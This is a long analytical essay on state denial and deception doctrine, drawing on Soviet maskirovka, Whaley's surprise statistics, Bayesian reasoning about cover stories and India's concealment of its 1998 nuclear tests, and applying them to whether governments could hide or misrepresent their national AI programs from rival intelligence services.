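# Denial and deception doctrine, and whether a state could mislead rivals about its AI progress

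## Denial, deception and what a state could hide about its AI

Western intelligence services use the term "denial and deception" for a state's combined effort to keep true information from a rival and put false information in its place. The practice is old, but its formal study in the United States dates mostly from the early 1980s, when officials around President Reagan began to suspect that the Soviet Union was misleading American satellites and arms negotiators. Bruce (2020), in *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline*, recounts that Reagan signed a directive in 1983 ordering a national capability for analyzing deception. Its drafters had in mind maskirovka, the Soviet doctrine that combines camouflage, imitation, feints, secrecy and disinformation. Bruce, who worked on the problem at the CIA in those years, thinks the United States later let the skill lapse.

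Denial and deception now matter for artificial intelligence because governments want to know how far their rivals have got with it, and a state that is being watched has a reason to manage what its rivals see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary, dates American monitoring of Chinese AI to about 2015 and says it is safe to assume that China watches American laboratories too.

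### The basic terms

The usual definitions of denial and deception come from Godson and Wirtz's *Strategic Denial and Deception* (2000). Denial is the attempt to block information that an opponent could use to learn the truth, and deception is the effort to make an opponent believe something false. The target is the government or intelligence service that the deceiver is trying to mislead, and the cover story is the false account that explains what the target can still see. According to Godson and Wirtz, a deception works only when the target accepts the cover story and acts on it in a way that serves the deceiver.

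Bruce defines the same terms from the target's point of view. In his version, denial degrades the collection of intelligence, and deception manipulates collection, analysis or public opinion with material that may be false, misleading or "even true but tailored". Including true material makes the definition much broader, because a government could mislead a rival without lying if it published accurate test results for its weaker AI systems and nothing about its stronger ones.

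A channel is any route by which information reaches the target, such as a satellite, an agent, a newspaper or a diplomat. Godson and Wirtz point out that a deceiver doesn't need its own channel. A visiting academic or business traveler who seems to stumble on a fact is a convincing carrier for it.

A signature is an observable trace that an activity leaves, such as heat, power use, purchases or staff movements. A state can fake its signatures. From the late 1940s the Soviet Union built deep underground command posts, including two near Chekhov and Sharapovo outside Moscow, from which its leaders could have run a nuclear war. The builders made the sites look like research and development facilities from above. According to Bruce, American satellites photographed the sites, but analysts misclassified them until the early 1980s, when a US Air Force group worked out their purpose by looking for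 anomalies and changes across ten years of images.

Godson and Wirtz call denial and deception strategic only when it directly affects a nation's fortune and targets the top of a government or military command, on a subject that a head of state, minister or senior commander would handle in person. Covering a gun with painted canvas would not count, but misleading a president about whether a rival is close to a decisive weapon would. Misleading a president about a rival's AI would count too, provided that the president would act on the false belief. Such a campaign also requires a coherent plan, knowledge of how the target thinks, and feedback on what the target has come to believe.

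### How one state watches another

American intelligence agencies sort their sources into six collection disciplines, according to *What is Intelligence?*, a public guide from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Imagery intelligence covers pictures made by cameras, radar and other sensors. Signals intelligence covers intercepted communications and electronic emissions. Human intelligence comes from people, including spies, but more of it than the public supposes comes from open contacts such as military attachés. Measurement and signature intelligence analyzes physical traces to identify what produced them. Geospatial intelligence combines imagery with geographic information. Open-source intelligence uses anything publicly available, from journals to commercial databases.

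No intelligence discipline is dedicated to financial and commercial records. Some are public, and an intelligence service has to steal, intercept or ask for the rest. These records matter a great deal for AI because a handful of companies design most of the world's AI chips and keep accounts of what they sell. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to verify international AI agreements, outsiders can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the company that owns them.

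The older methods also apply to AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes using satellite and aerial images, including infrared ones, and the records of companies that supply data centers with specialized parts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds spies, whistleblowers, accidental leaks, intercepted communications and the study of power grids. It estimates that 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, draw about 130 megawatts.

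A deceiver can try to feed false information through any of these routes. Even without deception, the estimates are imprecise. The research group Epoch AI estimates chip sales from company earnings, analysts' figures and press reports, and most of the 90% confidence intervals in its *AI Chip Sales* span roughly a factor of two.

### What goes into AI progress

Four inputs drive improvements in AI systems: compute, algorithms, data and researchers. Compute is processing power. Developers use it to run experiments, train models and run the finished models for users, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains, so the same data centre can serve different purposes. Algorithms are the methods by which a system learns, and a better algorithm needs less compute to get the same result. Data is what the system learns from. Researchers devise the methods and run the experiments,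 but their number is becoming a poorer guide to how much work is done. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the American developer delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems.

Compute is the easiest of the four for an outsider to count. Anthropic has called it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, in a statement that Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which expresses any stock of AI chips as the number of H100s with the same processing power. For $N$ chips of one type, Epoch AI calculates it as

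$$\text{H100-equivalents} = N \times \frac{\text{peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip}}{\text{peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100}}$$

Google's TPUv7 chip performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. In the third quarter of 2026, the chipmaker Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPU chips, about 65% more than in the quarter before. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts their processing power at 2 million H100-equivalents, double the previous quarter's figure. An observer who counted only chips would have missed part of the growth, because the newer chips were more powerful. H100-equivalents are based on specifications on paper, however, and actual performance can differ.

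A larger difficulty is that hardware does not determine how good the resulting systems are. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model built with much less money and infrastructure than leading American models required. Its developers partly credited better algorithms. Senior officials from two American administrations said they were surprised. AI Frontiers uses the episode to argue that chips and data centers are unreliable proxies for progress. That seems right, but the episode is weak evidence about deception, because nothing in that account suggests that anyone had misled the officials. Godson and Wirtz warn that bias, office politics and excessive secrecy inside a government can produce the same kind of error without a deceiver.

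### The model outsiders see and the model they do not

Anyone can test a released model, but outsiders can't test one that its developer keeps internal. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, notes that when the Chinese company Zhipu released its newest model for download, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology identified it as the most capable downloadable model for cyber operations. The same report describes Mythos Preview, an American model deemed too dangerous for general release, and says that five months later an American developer judged Zhipu's model comparable to it at building complete cyberattack tools. During those five months, a rival that judged the state of the art by downloadable models would have underestimated it.

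The speed of AI progress is even harder to see from outside. In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure of how well 13 of its models, going back to 2022, predict text from its own codebase. The measure is log-perplexity, and lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, some seven times faster. This is one measure on one company's code, and it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a mass of text. It leaves out the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems and write software (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Still, the acceleration dates from February, and the public did not get the data until November.

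Companies withhold such figures for ordinary commercial reasons. OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that publication "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). When the evaluation group METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company gave it extensive access but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of this evidence was open to several plausible readings, even for researchers who had seen all of it. Anthropic wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that "Today, the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs." A state that wanted to practice denial would find that companies already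 keep much of the relevant information secret.

### Five things a state could misrepresent

To ask whether a state could "hide its AI" is to run together several questions that can have different answers. A state could misrepresent:

- that a program exists at all;
- its size, in chips, power, money or staff;
- what its systems can do;
- how fast it is advancing;
- what it is for.

A rival can learn some facts about a state's AI program without learning others, as an invented case shows. Suppose a government opens a national center for climate modeling with 100,000 H100s. Its rival photographs the halls, estimates the power supply at 130 megawatts and uses that figure to calculate roughly the right number of chips. The rival now knows that the center exists and how big it is. It does not know that a third of the machines are training a model to break into foreign networks, because the center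 regularly publishes honest papers on rainfall. Then a technician tells one of the rival's attachés that the model has broken into a well-defended test network. The rival now knows roughly what the model can do and can guess at its purpose, but it still does not know how much the model has improved over the last year.

This cover story might not hold. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives almost the same example from the inspector's side, noting that a major AI company could arouse suspicion just by claiming to spend a billion dollars' worth of compute on weather simulations. But states have hidden the purpose of visible activity before. In the late 1920s Germany, which the Treaty of Versailles barred from having an air force, ran "Advertising Squadrons" that supposedly offered skywriting. The aircraft flew in plain view, and Godson and Wirtz identify the squadrons as the first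 operational units of the new German air force.

### Why a state would mislead its rivals

One motive for deception is to hide strength, or progress toward it, so that rivals don't attack before the state is ready. Godson and Wirtz conclude from Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear complex in June 1981 that a weapons program faces direct military action if rivals detect it too early. They also suggest, in a footnote and without testing the idea, that successful concealment may explain why states so seldom launch preventive wars against rising powers. The same motive applies to AI if governments expect preventive sabotage of any state's bid for AI dominance, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe. AI Frontiers argues that, under that threat, China would be acting rationally if it spread false information that understated its progress.

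A state that has fallen behind in AI may also want to hide its weakness, because a rival that knew of it could press harder in a negotiation or a crisis. Dependence on a rival's technology is one such weakness. The House Homeland Security Committee asserts that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The claim deserves some caution because the committee is arguing for measures against Chinese models, but any developer that did rely on extracted capabilities would prefer its rivals to think the work was its own.

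The remaining motive is to exaggerate strength, which involves planting false claims as well as keeping quiet about shortcomings. Weimar Germany had concealed its rearmament, but within a few years the country's situation had changed, and Hitler, as Godson and Wirtz note, used similar techniques to inflate Germany's military achievements and intimidate his opponents.

Because rivals may deliberately understate or overstate their AI progress, an analyst can't correct for the deception by adjusting every estimate in the same direction. Mistakes in either direction are harmful. AI Frontiers gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares to sabotage a supposed AI surge, but the chips are meant for a nationwide cloud computing service. In the second, American agencies miss a powerful new model design until it is too late.

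*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open research questions how large the danger of secret AI projects is and what governments could do to detect them. Both questions need separate answers for a project's existence, size, capability, speed and purpose. For each, the evidence has to show whether a state could keep a competent and suspicious rival misinformed, for how long, and through which channel the rival would most likely learn the truth.

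## How a deception is built and how often it works

The Soviet army began to write deception into its doctrine in the 1920s. *Maskirovka* literally means masking, and at first it meant little more than camouflage, but a 1924 directive to the higher commands already covered concealment, imitation, feints and disinformation. In practice, concealment came to include nets, smoke screens, radio silence and movement by night. Imitation meant dummy tanks, guns and bridges. Feints included attacks well away from the main thrust, and disinformation included false orders, inaccurate maps and untrue stories for journalists.

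The same directive required deception to be active, natural, varied and continuous. Besides hiding his troops, a commander had to show the enemy something false, make it fit its surroundings, avoid repeating himself and keep the deception going without a break.

Georgy Zhukov did all of this in the summer of 1942, before his attack on the German-held salient around Rzhev and Vyazma, west of Moscow. He simulated a second army massing near Yukhnov, about 200 kilometers to the south. Seven companies of soldiers built 833 dummy tanks, guns, trucks, field kitchens and fuel tanks. A few real tanks drove around to leave tracks, and radio operators exchanged false messages with headquarters. When German aircraft bombed the dummies, the soldiers fired back and lit bottles of fuel to imitate burning vehicles. The real troops gathered at night in thick forest. German bombers attacked a false railhead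 but not the two working ones, and the German army moved three tank divisions and a motorized division towards Yukhnov. Zhukov's armies then advanced 40 kilometers in two days. Other commanders on the same front also tried deception that year, but planned it badly and mostly failed.

After the war, the doctrine expanded beyond the battlefield. In the 1944 Soviet Military Encyclopedia, maskirovka still concerned where forces were and what they were about to do. By the 1978 edition, strategic maskirovka also covered political and military capabilities, intentions and timing, and its tools included economic and diplomatic measures. Soviet theorists regarded war as an extension of politics, so they thought deception had to begin in peacetime to work in war. The later version is the relevant one for AI, because a state might want to misrepresent what its systems can do, what they are for and how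 fast they are improving.

### Hiding and showing

Western writers came to the subject later and tried to find its general structure. In *Cheating and Deception*, Bell and Whaley treat military deception as one branch of a craft that also includes magic tricks and cheating at cards. In their scheme, every deception hides something real and shows something false, and there are three ways to do each. The Soviet examples in the table are approximate matches, since most real operations mix several methods.

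| Method | What it does | Soviet example |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Makes the real thing invisible | Armies move at night before Stalingrad and lie under camouflage by day |
| Repackaging | Makes the real thing look like something else | A car factory builds tanks |
| Dazzling | Leaves the real thing in view but confuses the observer | Seventeen false bridges over the Don surround five real ones |
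| Mimicking | Copies the features of a real thing | Radio operators near Yukhnov imitate an army's traffic |
| Inventing | Displays something that does not exist | Dummy tanks and guns near Yukhnov |
| Decoying | Draws attention elsewhere | Boats and bridging equipment appear on the quiet Voronezh Front |

In an AI program, some of these methods would cost much more than others. A dummy tank can be crude if it only has to fool a pilot passing overhead. A dummy data center that had to fool analysts studying infrared images and the power grid would need to use about as much power, and give off about as much heat, as a real one. Repackaging is far cheaper because the building, chips and power are all real and only the stated purpose is false.

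### What the deceiver needs

*Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980), a collection of papers written for the CIA, argues that a deception should be judged by whether the deceiver gained anything from what the target did in response. It notes that people often call a deception successful as soon as the target believes it.

A target can also act as the deceiver wishes without believing the deception. Allied inspectors policed German disarmament from 1920 to 1926 and found violations, but no convincing proof that they were systematic. Their governments accepted the mundane explanations they were given. According to Godson and Wirtz, a British naval inspector named Fanshawe later told his German counterpart, "Not one word you uttered was true," and thanked him for lying cleverly enough that the inspectors could accept it. Godson and Wirtz conclude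 that governments often prefer a palatable lie to disturbing information. If so, a state that broke an AI treaty might not need a very good cover story, provided its rivals wanted a reason not to act.

Godson and Wirtz set out four requirements for a successful campaign. The first is a coherent plan. The deceiver has to decide in advance what it wants the target to do, and predict how the target will react both if the deception works and if it fails. These predictions are often wishful, as when Soviet leaders misjudged what would follow from hiding missiles in Cuba in 1962. The plan also has to coordinate many departments, so that some spread the false story while others withhold the truth. A state misleading rivals about its AI program would have to include many organizations in this plan, because chip importers, power companies, universities and developers all know part of the truth.

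The deceiver also has to know the target's history, culture and bureaucratic habits well enough to tell a false story the target will find plausible. It needs channels for passing that story to the target, and planners with enough authority and imagination to open new ones. It also needs feedback, because it is foolhardy for a government to base a policy on a deception without knowing whether the target believes it. When the target is an open society, some of this feedback is public. For example, when the House Homeland Security Committee published its view that much of China's AI progress rests on American models, Chinese officials could read it and judge whether to encourage that belief.

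### Confusing the target or misleading it

Daniel and Herbig divide deceptions by their effect. An ambiguity-increasing deception leaves the target unsure what to believe, which leads it to delay or spread its forces thinly. Before the Allied invasion of Sicily in 1943, the British threatened several other places around the Mediterranean and staged two postponements of invasions they never meant to carry out. German officers later testified that they had been unsure where and when to expect an attack.

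A misleading deception reduces ambiguity by making one wrong explanation attractive. In 1941 Germany could not hide the armies it was massing on the Soviet border, so it passed them off as part of an exercise linked to the invasion of Britain. Stalin also expected Hitler to issue an ultimatum before attacking, and the Germans built on that expectation. The German attack on June 22 took him by surprise.

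Misleading a target helps the deceiver more but is harder to achieve. Prudent commanders rarely rely entirely on one expectation, and a target that delays its decision may end up only confused. Daniel and Herbig therefore treat the two types as ends of a scale, and think a deception usually shifts from misleading the target towards creating ambiguity.

The value of ambiguity is easy to calculate. Suppose that an attacker can strike any of $n$ sites, that all of them look equally credible, and that the defender has enough troops for only one. The defender picks the right site with probability $1/n$, so the attack meets no defense with probability

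$$P = 1 - \frac{1}{n}.$$

With one possible site, the attacker has no chance of avoiding the defense. With two it has a 50% chance, with three 67% and with nine 89%. Going from $n-1$ sites to $n$ adds only $1/(n(n-1))$ to the chance, which is 50 percentage points for the second site but about 1 for the tenth. Whaley (1969), in *Stratagem*, a study of deception and surprise in 20th-century wars, similarly points out that going from three options to nine at least triples the planning, the false messages and the dummies, but adds little to the chance of success.

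Whaley therefore prefers a deception that leaves the target "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong." Two sites, one real and one decoy, are enough if the target picks the decoy. A single decoy that fools the target nine times out of ten works as well as nine decoys that are each as credible as the real site. In practice, Whaley would still add a third option, because the target may never notice the decoy, and the third option would then leave some uncertainty to protect the real plan.

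The formula holds only if the defender has one guess. This is roughly true of a battle, but a rival looking for a secret AI data center could inspect suspicious sites one after another. Suppose there are ten sites, each inspection shows for certain whether the project is there, and the project doesn't move. The chance that the rival has not found it falls from 90% after one inspection to 50% after five, and the search takes five and a half inspections on average. Decoys would then delay discovery by an amount that depends on how quickly the rival could check each site.

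### Why a cover story works

In 1980 L. Daniel Maxim and three colleagues, including Whaley, wrote a study for the CIA that condensed this experience into ten maxims. The best known, Magruder's principle, is that it is easier to reinforce what the target already believes than to change its mind. Jones's lemma, named after the British scientific intelligence officer R. V. Jones, is that deception becomes harder as the target gains more independent channels of information. But if the deceiver controls several of the channels, their agreement makes the false story more convincing.

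Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows why both maxims should hold. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that a large new data center houses a covert AI project, let $\bar{H}$ be the hypothesis that it does not, and let $E$ be what the rival observes. Then

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\bar{H} \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\bar{H})} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \bar{H})}.$$

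The odds of a covert project after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the project exists than if it does not.

In an example with invented numbers, the rival starts with odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, that a site is a covert project. It then sees armed guards, a dedicated power line and no named customers. It expects these signs at 80% of covert projects but only 10% of ordinary commercial data centers. The likelihood ratio is therefore 8, which raises the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

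Now suppose that the government had announced that the building would store tax and health records. A real records center would also need guards and its own power supply, and would have no commercial customers. If 70% of real records centers show these signs, the likelihood ratio is only $0.8/0.7$, or about 1.14, and the probability barely moves, from 20% to 22%. The rival has seen exactly the same things. The cover story has made them almost useless as evidence, because they are now nearly as likely if the building is innocent. (The calculation assumes that the announcement itself gives nothing away. If governments rarely build records centers that large, it would.)

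Denial changes the same ratio by hiding the signs at covert sites. If the state removed the guards and disguised the power line at most of these sites, so that only 10% of them showed the signs, the ratio would be exactly 1. Seeing no signs would then be no reassurance either, which an analyst can easily forget.

Magruder's principle concerns the starting odds. A rival that gives a covert project only a 5% chance, and then sees the original evidence with its likelihood ratio of 8, ends up at about 30% and would probably still dismiss the project. In early November 1942 the chief of the German general staff, Kurt Zeitzler, thought that the Soviet army had no reserves worth mentioning. Weak and unsuccessful Soviet attacks north of Stalingrad had unintentionally encouraged that belief. Within weeks, the Soviet army had surrounded the German Sixth Army. The British already feared an invasion,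 and Whaley notes that Hitler's "flimsy" efforts kept them expecting one for more than a year after he had cancelled it.

People probably cling to their starting beliefs even more than the formula implies. Richards Heuer, in his paper on the psychology of deception in the collection by Daniel and colleagues, argues that even a target warned of deception will favor his first hypothesis and the evidence that fits it.

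Jones's lemma follows because the likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply. If three channels each give a ratio of 1.14, the rival's probability in the example rises only from 20% to 27%. Adding a fourth channel that the deceiver does not control, with a ratio of 8, raises it to 75%. Many small leaks can do similar damage. Ten channels at 1.14 would take the rival from 20% to about 49%. But the channels have to be independent, so five newspapers that repeat one ministry's briefing count as one channel.

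An AI program leaves traces in chip sales, power records, satellite images, job moves and published research, and different people control each of them. This looks like the situation where Jones expected deception to be hardest. For example, a cover story for a new building would not explain why forty well-known researchers had stopped publishing.

Repeated false alarms can also weaken a warning. In Whaley's data, false alerts preceded 17 of 102 surprises but only 3 of 61 operations in which the victim was not surprised. The deceiver doesn't always have to stage them. Almost half of the operations to which Whaley could apply a deadline started late. In at least 5 of the 17 cases, an agent's warning was accurate when he sent it, but the attacker then postponed, so the agent lost credibility just before he warned of the actual attack. An informant who correctly reported the planned date of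 an AI training run could lose credibility in the same way if late chips delayed the run.

The maxims also contain warnings for the deceiver. Information that comes too easily attracts suspicion, so the target should have to work for the false evidence. A deception can also have unwanted side effects, known as the "monkey's paw" after the story of a paw whose owner gets his wishes in ways he regrets. A government that understated its AI capabilities might also mislead its own ministries, investors and allies.

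### Whaley's numbers

The most common evidence that deception works is Whaley's *Stratagem*, which covers 168 military operations from 16 wars between 1914 and 1968. Of these, 68 are cases of strategic surprise or deception, which he believed were nearly all that occurred in those wars. Another 47 are tactical examples he selected, and the remaining 53 are battles he chose because they involved neither surprise nor deception.

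His coding keeps cause and effect apart. He counted deception as present if the attacker intended to mislead, whether or not it worked, and surprise as present if the victim failed to predict the action. Otherwise the two could have been linked by definition. For the 67 strategic cases that he added in time to tabulate, the results were:

| | Surprise | No surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 49 | 7 |
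| No deception | 11 | not in this group |

Surprise accompanied 49 of 56 strategic deceptions (87.5%) and 25 of 28 tactical ones (89%). Of the strategic deceptions, 35 came from the Second World War, but the rate was similar among the rest, at 19 of 21. Attackers also lost fewer men relative to their victims when they achieved surprise. After Whaley dropped the most extreme tenth of cases, the victim lost 6.3 men for each man the attacker lost when there was both surprise and deception, 2.0 when there was surprise alone and 1.1 when there was neither.

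Another of Whaley's findings is less famous but probably more useful here. In every case he studied, the victim received some more or less specific warning. Attackers achieved surprise anyway, which suggests that a leak does not by itself defeat a deception, since the victim still has to recognize the true report among the false ones.

Godson and Wirtz give a success rate of 83% for 230 deception campaigns, citing *Stratagem* and notes of remarks that Whaley made at a Georgetown University colloquium in 1999. It is hard to tell what the 83% is a share of. *Stratagem* has only 168 operations. A database that Whaley drafted in 1979 has 232 battles, which is close to 230, but he counts 93 strategic deceptions in it. In the 1969 data, a similar share of strategic surprises involved deception (49 of 60, or 82%), but that does not measure how often deception succeeds.

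These figures probably overstate how often deceptions succeed. In his introduction to the 2007 reprint, Whaley says that about halfway through the research he made it a rule to look closely for deception wherever a source reported surprise. This is a sensible way to find hidden deceptions, but it finds successful ones more readily than failures. A feint that nobody fell for may not appear in the histories he read. If he missed 14 failed strategic deceptions, the true success rate would be 70%, and if he missed 42, it would be 50%.

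Whaley certainly missed some cases. His list of surprises and deceptions omits Zhukov's attack at Rzhev and the Stalingrad counteroffensive, both of which succeeded, as well as the botched Soviet efforts of the same summer. He was also working before Britain and the United States opened most of their wartime files on deception. Undiscovered successes would push the true success rate up, so the omissions don't all bias his figure in the same direction, but nobody has measured the size of the error. By 2007 Whaley knew of three substantial analyses that built on his work and no real attempt to replicate it. This may be partly because many people thought the study of cheating dangerous, perhaps immoral, and not worth funding, as he and Bell complain in *Cheating and Deception*.

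The data also cannot show how much difference deception made. That would require knowing how often attackers achieved surprise without it. Whaley picked his 53 uneventful battles by hand and says they are not a statistical sample, so their share of the total is not meaningful. Commanders who use deception may also be better at keeping secrets and moving fast, and would have surprised their enemies more often anyway.

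Surprise is also a generous measure of success. Daniel and Herbig's standard requires that the deceiver benefit, which happens less often. Of 28 amphibious operations that used deception, 17 went as planned or better, 5 fell below expectations and 6 ended in defeat. At Tanga in German East Africa in 1914, the British had surprise and far greater numbers but took advantage of neither.

These cases differ from an AI program most in how long the deception must last. Whaley included only operations that opened a war, a campaign or a major battle, so the deceiver had a date after which the lie no longer mattered. Daniel and Herbig accept that events eventually expose almost every deception, and require only that the target believe it for long enough. An AI program has no such date and may run for years, giving the rival time to collect more evidence, compare it with old evidence and assign new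 analysts. The only long weapons program among Whaley's strategic cases is the American atomic bomb, which he lists as the surprise at Hiroshima, and one program is too few to give a success rate.

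## Hiding preparations from satellites: India before the 1998 nuclear tests

In May 1998 India exploded five nuclear devices at a desert site that American satellites had been photographing for years, but the American government had no warning of the first three. American officials knew about the site, near Pokhran in the state of Rajasthan, because India had tested its first device there in 1974. They also knew that India could build more devices, but not that its new government had decided to test or that the final preparations were under way.

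### The photograph of 1995

In late 1995, American analysts noticed unusual work at Pokhran. Burr (2013), a historian at the National Security Archive in Washington, has published some of the emails that officials exchanged about it. In one, an official described the evidence as "clear as mud." Trucks and workers had gathered at one drill site. At another, the cables that would carry measurements out of a test shaft seemed to change shape between satellite pictures, perhaps only because the camera angle was different.

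Washington acted on it anyway. In December the American ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed Prime Minister P. V. Narasimha Rao's principal secretary a satellite photograph of the site and warned that a test would "backfire" against India. The *New York Times* reported the suspicions on December 15, and President Clinton telephoned Rao. India's foreign minister denied that his country had planned a test, and none followed.

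It is less clear whether American pressure stopped a test. David Jeremiah, the retired admiral who led the official inquiry in 1998, believed that it probably had, according to the CIA's transcript of his press conference (1998). But Burr writes that Rao had authorized only the preparations and was not going to go ahead with a test. In January 1996, the State Department's intelligence bureau similarly judged that it would be "vintage Rao" to let the scientists prepare for a test but not carry it out.

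By showing the Indians the photograph, Wisner also revealed how much detail American cameras recorded and which movements analysts treated as signs of a test. Jeremiah said that such a glimpse gives a state "some insights into what you would want to do to cover that." In a report for Congress, *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, Best (1998) says only that the protest may have had this effect.

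India could also see what its site looked like from above with its own IRS-1C satellite, which photographed Pokhran in April 1996. Gupta and Pabian (1998), in *Commercial Satellite Imagery and the CTBT Verification Process*, found the same changes in that picture as in a French commercial one taken a month earlier. New security perimeters had appeared since March 1995, along with many vehicle tracks around the crater left by the 1974 test. In an essay written before the 1998 tests, Gupta and Pabian also predicted that states outside the test ban treaty might use commercial images to work out how to conceal their own testing. But India could not tell from its own pictures which of the visible details American analysts cared about, and could learn that only from the Americans.

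Jeremiah defended the disclosure, arguing that intelligence has value only if a government uses it, though the government need not reveal all its evidence and should look for new indicators afterwards. The disclosure seems less worthwhile if Rao was never going to test, because Washington then revealed its indicators for nothing, but nobody in Washington could have been sure of that in December 1995. A government that confronted a rival over a hidden AI project would face the same choice, since the rival would learn the most about what to hide next time from the most convincing evidence.

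### A site that was always busy

Atal Bihari Vajpayee, the leader of the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), became prime minister in May 1996 and lasted less than two weeks. He approved a test, then withdrew his approval because his government was likely to fall. *Learning to Think the Unthinkable* (Fair, 2005), a study based partly on interviews with American officials, reports that US intelligence noticed more activity that spring. It apparently did not notice that Indian scientists had already placed at least one nuclear device in a shaft. Reconnaissance photographs showed preparations again in October 1996, according to the Wisconsin Project's *India-Pakistan* (1998), but by mid-December India had cleared the site.

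American analysts had therefore seen apparent preparations three times in about a year, and no test had followed. Jeremiah said that much of the activity of 1995 and 1996 had also occurred earlier in the decade and continued afterwards, so analysts had to judge whether the last few days before a test looked any different. Suppose the site was busy in nine ordinary months out of ten and certain to be busy before a test. The likelihood ratio of seeing activity there would be $1/0.9$, or about 1.1, so the activity would be almost no evidence of a coming test.

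Some of this activity probably had nothing to do with any particular test. An Indian army engineer recalls in Swarajya's *A Phenomenal Pokhran Mission From Site Selection To Shaft Sinking* that his regiment began two shafts in February 1981 and sank them to more than 600 feet. The soldiers told nearby villagers that the army was looking for water for a permanent camp. They actually wanted dry ground, but water kept pouring into the shafts as they dug. Other regiments then maintained the shafts until 1998.

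### The preparations of 1998

The BJP campaigned in the early 1998 election on a promise to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons," and Vajpayee took office on March 19. The most detailed chronology is the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2001), which draws partly on a book by the Indian journalist Raj Chengappa. In this account, Vajpayee told his senior scientists on March 20 to be ready, and work began at once. He gave the go-ahead around April 9, after winning a vote of confidence, and the scientists said they needed 30 days.

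The scientists then chose May 11 for the test, partly because of two men's schedules. India's president, who knew nothing of the plan, would be touring Latin America until May 10, and a test during his trip would have embarrassed him. Rajagopala Chidambaram, the head of the atomic energy commission, could not miss his daughter's wedding on April 27 without arousing suspicion.

American records confirm in outline how India hid the work. Jeremiah said that the Indians had avoided the signs they had learned were useful to American analysts in 1995 and 1996, and that apparently only a limited number of senior people knew about the tests. The details come mostly from Indian accounts that appeared after the operation succeeded, when those involved had little reason to play down its cleverness.

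In those accounts, army engineers did much of the work at night and returned heavy equipment to the same parking places by dawn. They buried cables under sand and replanted the vegetation. Clark (2021), in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test*, adds that scientists traveled in small groups under false names and wore army fatigues at the site to look like maintenance crews in satellite pictures. A photograph shows camouflage netting over a shaft. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, if this was one of the old shafts, a cover suddenly appearing after almost two decades could have given the work away.

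The engineers are also supposed to have timed their work for when no satellite was overhead. Thomson (1998), in *India evaded sypsats?*, tested whether this was possible using public orbital data for five American satellites. He found gaps of several hours, usually twice a day, in the week before the tests, and the first explosions fell within one of them. His calculation shows that India had the opportunity, but it doesn't show that anyone in India planned around the gaps. He acknowledged that the United States might have had other satellites he didn't know about.

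Sandstorms are a weaker explanation. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, reportedly told lawmakers that India had deliberately picked the stormy season. Blowing sand covers tracks and obscures ordinary photographs, and hot ground makes it harder for infrared sensors to detect people and machines. But two of the five satellites used radar, which works through dust. If the chronology is right, May 11 was also the earliest practical date after an election in March, so India probably benefited from the weather without having chosen it.

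### Reassurance from people who did not know

Fewer people knew about the tests than is usual even for secret weapons work. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the defense minister, George Fernandes, was not among them. In *SHAKTI 98*, Chand (2020), a retired Indian general, recalls that even the corps commander did not learn the actual timing until the second week of May.

This secrecy also made India's reassurances more convincing. Jeremiah mentioned evidence that some Indian leaders had not known what was going on, and an official who doesn't know about a test can deny it sincerely. But Vajpayee had already approved the tests several days before he met an American delegation led by Bill Richardson, the ambassador to the United Nations, on April 14. American officials told Fair that Vajpayee said there was no need to worry and described his plans for a strategic review and a national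 security council.

Vajpayee had in fact appointed a three-person task force on April 10 to begin the review. American observers knew that such reviews could take years in India and assumed he would not test before this one was finished. The reassurance fits Magruder's principle, because it supported something Washington already wanted to believe. Officials Fair interviewed at several American agencies thought the BJP government had deliberately misled them. When a reporter asked Jeremiah whether India had practiced deception, he said only that it had run "an effective denial activity."

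### The missile range at Chandipur

In the most elaborate part of the story, India used Chandipur, a missile range on its east coast more than a thousand miles from Pokhran, as a decoy. The account goes back to an *Indian Express* report of May 15, 1998, four days after the first tests. India was preparing to fire a Trishul, a small anti-aircraft missile of little interest to Washington. According to Geospatial World's *Pokharan '98*, engineers moved in more equipment than the firing required and made the preparations look like those for an Agni, an intermediate-range ballistic missile. India also issued international aviation notices and did not try to hide the presence of important scientists. American satellites then supposedly concentrated on Chandipur and neglected Pokhran.

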